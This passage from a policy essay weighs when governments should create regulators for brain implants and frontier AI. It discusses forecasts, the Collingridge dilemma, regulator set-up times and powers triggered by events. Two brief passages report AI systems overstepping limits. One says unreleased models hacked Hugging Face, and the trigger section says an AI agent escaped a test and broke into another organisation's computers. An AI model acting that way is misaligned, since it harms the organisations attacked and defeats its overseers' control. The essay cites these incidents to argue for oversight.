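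Participants also have interests. Someone who depends on one company's implant could lose support for it if the board punishes that company, and the coalition would like companies to pay participants, which could also tie them to the company. Trial volunteers also wanted an implant badly enough to have brain surgery, and more cautious patients might disagree with the coalition's request for more flexible rules on who may join trials. Giving two seats to users of different makers' devices, and having each user withdraw from decisions about their own device, would reduce the problem.

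It makes sense for people to have a veto over what is done to their own bodies. Doctors should need a patient's agreement to remove a working implant except in an emergency, and medical law already requires consent to surgery. Philosophers disagree about whether protecting patients in this way needs new rights. *Consent in flux* (2026) describes one argument that removing a brain-computer interface from someone who wants to keep it violates their mental integrity, and another that existing rights can cover many such concerns.

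Leggett's case shows that a veto is of little use without money. Suppose a trial has ten participants, and each needs $10,000 a year for support and $50,000 for removal. To support everyone for five years and then remove every implant, a company would need to set aside $1 million before the trial began. A large firm could easily afford that, but a university team might not be able to run the trial, so a public fund might have to cover part of the cost.

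A collective veto over the rules is harder to defend. Minfin reports one count of at least 138 people who had received long-term BCI implants since 1998. A veto would let them decide for thousands of future patients, and for healthy workers whose employers might one day want them to have implants. Frontier AI has no comparable small group to hold the veto, and giving everyone a veto would stop every release.

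### Does public control bring the ignorance back?

If legislators set up an expert body because voters know too little, it is reasonable to worry about putting voters back in charge of it. From the 1950s, American towns held hundreds of referendums on adding fluoride to drinking water, and voters rejected it in most of them, although studies had shown that it reduced children's tooth decay. A referendum on the safe limit for current in a brain implant would be at least as bad an idea.

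Most of these methods don't require the public to answer that sort of question. The judges in the airbag case didn't need to know how to design an airbag to see that the agency had skipped an obvious option. When a power is about to expire, legislators have to decide whether they still want it, and they can ask experts how it has worked.

The British jurors are the best test of the objection, because they started with almost no knowledge. One couldn't see why anybody would want the brain data of a person with no interesting thoughts. After a few hours they were asking whether companies had tested their devices on a varied enough population, and whether the ICO had enough staff to approve products one by one. They couldn't have checked whether a headband detects tiredness, and nobody asked them to. Experts should answer that question, but the public has at least as good a claim as experts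 to decide whether an employer may use a headband that works.

A specialist could tell jurors what a headband's sensors record, and a lawyer could tell them who gets the data. But the most important facts about a frontier model may be in internal test results that only the developer has. A jury asked whether to allow the model's release would then know only what the company had disclosed, as would voters, unless the regulator had the power to obtain the results and a duty to publish what it safely could.

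## Is mid-century the right date?

To examine a dangerous AI model or a new kind of implant, a regulator must exist by the time someone builds it. Whether 2050 is soon enough therefore depends on when each technology will need close oversight and how long governments take to give a new body real powers.

### When healthy people might have implants

Implants that treat illness already have regulators, so new regulation would be needed mostly for augmentation. RAND researchers found that no brain-computer interface on sale has yet reliably achieved augmentation in real conditions.

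In 2023 the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, asked a group of neurosurgeons and neuroscientists what to expect from brain implants. Nearly everything they described was treatment. According to GESDA's *2023 Villars High Level Anticipation Workshop on Neuro-augmentation*, they thought implants would become wireless and record from more places within about five years. Over 10 to 25 years, or roughly 2033 to 2048, they hoped for restored sensation and bowel control, and for help with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases.

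The group also described two obstacles. People who want detailed signals from deep in the brain will still need surgery, because sensors outside the skull can't pick them up. Implants also give off heat when they process and send data, and above a certain data rate the heat would damage surrounding tissue. This limits how much data an implant can handle, but it doesn't rule out wireless implants, since Neuralink's is already wireless.

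Lack of knowledge about the brain may be a bigger obstacle. The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) quotes a Stanford University review that found scientists understand the circuits of only a few areas of the human brain. Stanford researchers have used AI and lasers to make mice see things that weren't there, but that is far from improving a healthy person's memory.

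Augmentation may arrive first without surgery. In experiments that GESDA describes, people wore a robotic extra thumb on one hand and controlled it with a toe. Their brains adapted quickly, and several companies are interested in giving such devices to manual workers. GESDA's experts also saw promise in headbands that improve sleep, which might improve memory. A regulator that waited for implants could miss thousands of workers augmented by wearable devices.

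### What military planners expected

The US Department of Defense asked a study group to look ahead to mid-century. In *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, the group (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) chose four technologies it judged feasible by 2050 or earlier: artificial eyes that see infrared light, enhanced hearing, threads under the skin that control muscles with pulses of light, and brain implants that exchange data with drones and other people. The group thought the brain implants would change warfare most.

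They expected special forces, pilots and drone operators to use neural implants by 2030, with wider military use by 2050. After 2050, augmentation would spread faster in the armed forces and the general public. Civilian demand, mainly for medical treatment, would drive most of the development.

This supports 2050 less than it seems to, because the department chose the year when it set the task and the group did not study how engineers would develop the technology. The group's forecast for 2030 already looks too early, since Neuralink's thirty or so participants are patients, and surgeons still don't know how fully they can reverse an implant. The group's findings also aren't official policy.

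Rickli, Knappe and colleagues (2026) also put military devices well behind medical ones. In *The Brain as a Battlefield*, they see the early stage of defence neurotechnology as a "window of opportunity" to regulate it.

### When AI might match the best experts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the shortest timeline. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. The update also puts the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

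Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Extending the trend in several ways gave them dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These dates agree fairly well, but most rest on a few measurements of one company, some of which come from its own staff.

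In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put that chance above 50%. Full automation is a later milestone than matching experts at research, so comparing the two dates exaggerates the disagreement.

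In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because people take time to adapt to new tools. He gives no date, but if he is right, governments may have many years to adjust labour law. They won't have as long to deal with cyberattacks, since unreleased OpenAI models have already hacked Hugging Face.

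The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. At the end of 2025 the group pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Then, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the speed-up that the group's members now think AI has produced had less than a 4% chance under even its fastest model.

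Most other forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Company leaders did better, though what they promised in six months generally took about six to 18 months.

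Predictions about implants, unlike those about AI, have tended to be too early. Musk's forecast of a thousand recipients by 2026 was about 30 times too high, and the study group's date for soldiers with implants will probably also pass without being met. These misses are a reason to expect implants later, and AI sooner, than a typical forecast, though two misses don't prove a pattern.

Faster progress in AI could also bring implants forward. According to GESDA, machine learning helped paralysed people write faster through implants, from 8 words a minute in 2017 to 65 by 2023. But AI can't make a patient's brain heal faster, and doctors still need ten years to find out whether an implant is safe for ten years.

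### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. Early on, a government can easily change the technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

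American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In 1926, a committee of experts advised the government that it had no good grounds for a ban but should fund more research. By the 1970s, the evidence that lead harmed children was much stronger, but millions of cars used the fuel and refineries were set up to make it. The United States did not finish phasing out leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

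Nobody yet sells brain implants for healthy people, so any rule would be easy to change, but legislators would be guessing at the harms. The OECD's *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system* recommends influencing the technology "upstream", before companies settle on designs, through soft law, technical standards, companies' own rules and experiments in public participation. A standard plug that let any firm repair an abandoned implant would be easy to agree on now but very hard to add after 50,000 operations.

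More than a billion people already use AI, but experts still can't agree on how likely frontier AI is to cause a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act shows how quickly an early law can go out of date. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. By that standard, delaying the publication of a model's weights is better than allowing it, because officials can end a delay but can't recall published weights.

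### How long regulators take

The table starts each count with the first official proposal that led to the body or the rules.

| | First proposal | Working powers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fertility authority | July 1984, by a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock | August 1991, when it began licensing clinics | 7 years |
| IAEA | December 1953, by President Eisenhower at the UN | 1957, when it opened; 1972, when the first agreement for full inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect | Under 4 years to open; about 18 to full inspections |
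| EU AI Act | April 2021, by the European Commission | August 2026, when the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 5 years |
| UNESCO's neurotechnology standard | 2021, when UNESCO published an ethics report | None; member states adopted it in November 2025 | 4 years to adoption |

Some of these times would be longer if counted from earlier events. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, so Britain took 13 years to license the treatment. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, seven years before Eisenhower's proposal. The European Brain Council calls UNESCO's 2021 report a landmark, but scientists had already asked for international rules on neurotechnology in 2017.

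The latest year in which governments could start is the year when they might need the powers, minus the time a similar body took. For example, the shortest AI forecast is for the end of 2027 and the AI Act took five years, so governments should have started by the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The next table does the same calculation for the other dates.

| When governments might need the powers | At the AI Act's pace (5 years) | At the fertility authority's pace (7 years) | At the pace of full nuclear inspections (18 years) |
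|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2022 | 2020 | 2009 |
| AI: 2030 (Patel) | 2025 | 2023 | 2012 |
| AI: 2040 (Erdil) | 2035 | 2033 | 2022 |
| Implants for augmentation: 2050 (Emanuel and colleagues) | 2045 | 2043 | 2032 |

A body that opened in 2050 would be 23 years late by Lifland and colleagues' forecast, 20 by Patel's and ten by Erdil's. Of these forecasts, only Erdil's, 2040, would give a government that started now enough time to get ready for AI, and an international inspectorate that took as long to set up as the nuclear one would be late even then. Planning around 2040 would also be risky, because Erdil thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every expert more than a decade earlier.

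2050 is a reasonable date for implants, and legislators could wait until the early 2040s to propose a licensing body for augmentation. But an international inspectorate for military implants would need to start by about 2032.

Governments can move much faster after a shock. In January 1947, 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a new Atomic Energy Commission took over American nuclear work from the army. But the commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict.

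Adding powers to an existing department is also quicker than creating a new one. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, most of its system could be running by late 2028, about two years after the bill's introduction. That would be soon enough for Patel's date but not for the shortest forecast.

Governments could also give regulators more time by slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but someone with legal powers would probably have to enforce the pause.

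### Powers that start when something happens

A law could set up an advisory panel now and list events that would give it more power. This would avoid much of the guessing about dates, and legislators could settle the details before a crisis.

American banking law has worked this way since 1991. As a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls past fixed levels, regulators must take tougher steps. When it falls to 2% of the bank's assets, they normally have to take control of the bank within 90 days. The rule worked poorly in the 2008 financial crisis because banks were slow to record their losses, and a bank was often close to failure by the time its reported capital reached the limit.

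A trigger for giving a panel new powers over AI should therefore occur well before a disaster, and someone other than the developer should measure it. For example, the panel could gain the power to inspect unreleased models when an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another organisation's computers. It could gain the power to approve large training runs when independent researchers estimate that AI has made a developer's research 1.5 times as fast. It could gain the power to halt training when AI can replace the developer's best researchers.

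The escape happened in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up has also passed 1.5. A law with these triggers would give an AI panel two of its three powers on its first day, so starting with a panel that only gives advice would gain little.

The triggers for implants are probably still years away. RAND's researchers set out to identify technical signs that would help officials to notice augmentation early, and signs like these could become legal triggers. A council on implants might gain powers when:

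- a company asks to test an implant in healthy people, so that the council can require money for removal before the first operation;
- independent studies show that a device takes healthy people beyond the normal human range in everyday conditions, with or without surgery, so that the council can license it for that purpose;
- an employer or an army offers such a device to its staff, so that the council can check whether they are free to refuse;
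- 10,000 people depend on the same decoder, so that the council can review every significant update.

Whoever decides whether an event has happened will come under pressure. A company could dispute the measurements, and a minister could ignore them. The US Supreme Court has accepted since 1892 that a law can take effect when the president finds that a stated fact is true, but a president who opposed the new powers might never make the finding. A safer law would let any of several bodies, such as a national science academy or the legislature's auditors, declare that an event had occurred. The new powers would start 30 days later unless the legislature passed a law to stop them.

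Some of the rules needed around implants don't depend on augmentation, so they shouldn't wait for a trigger. Companies already collect neural data from headsets, some employers use brain sensors, and patients have lost implants they wanted to keep. These rules would be useful in 2027, even if nobody licenses an implant for a healthy person until 2050.
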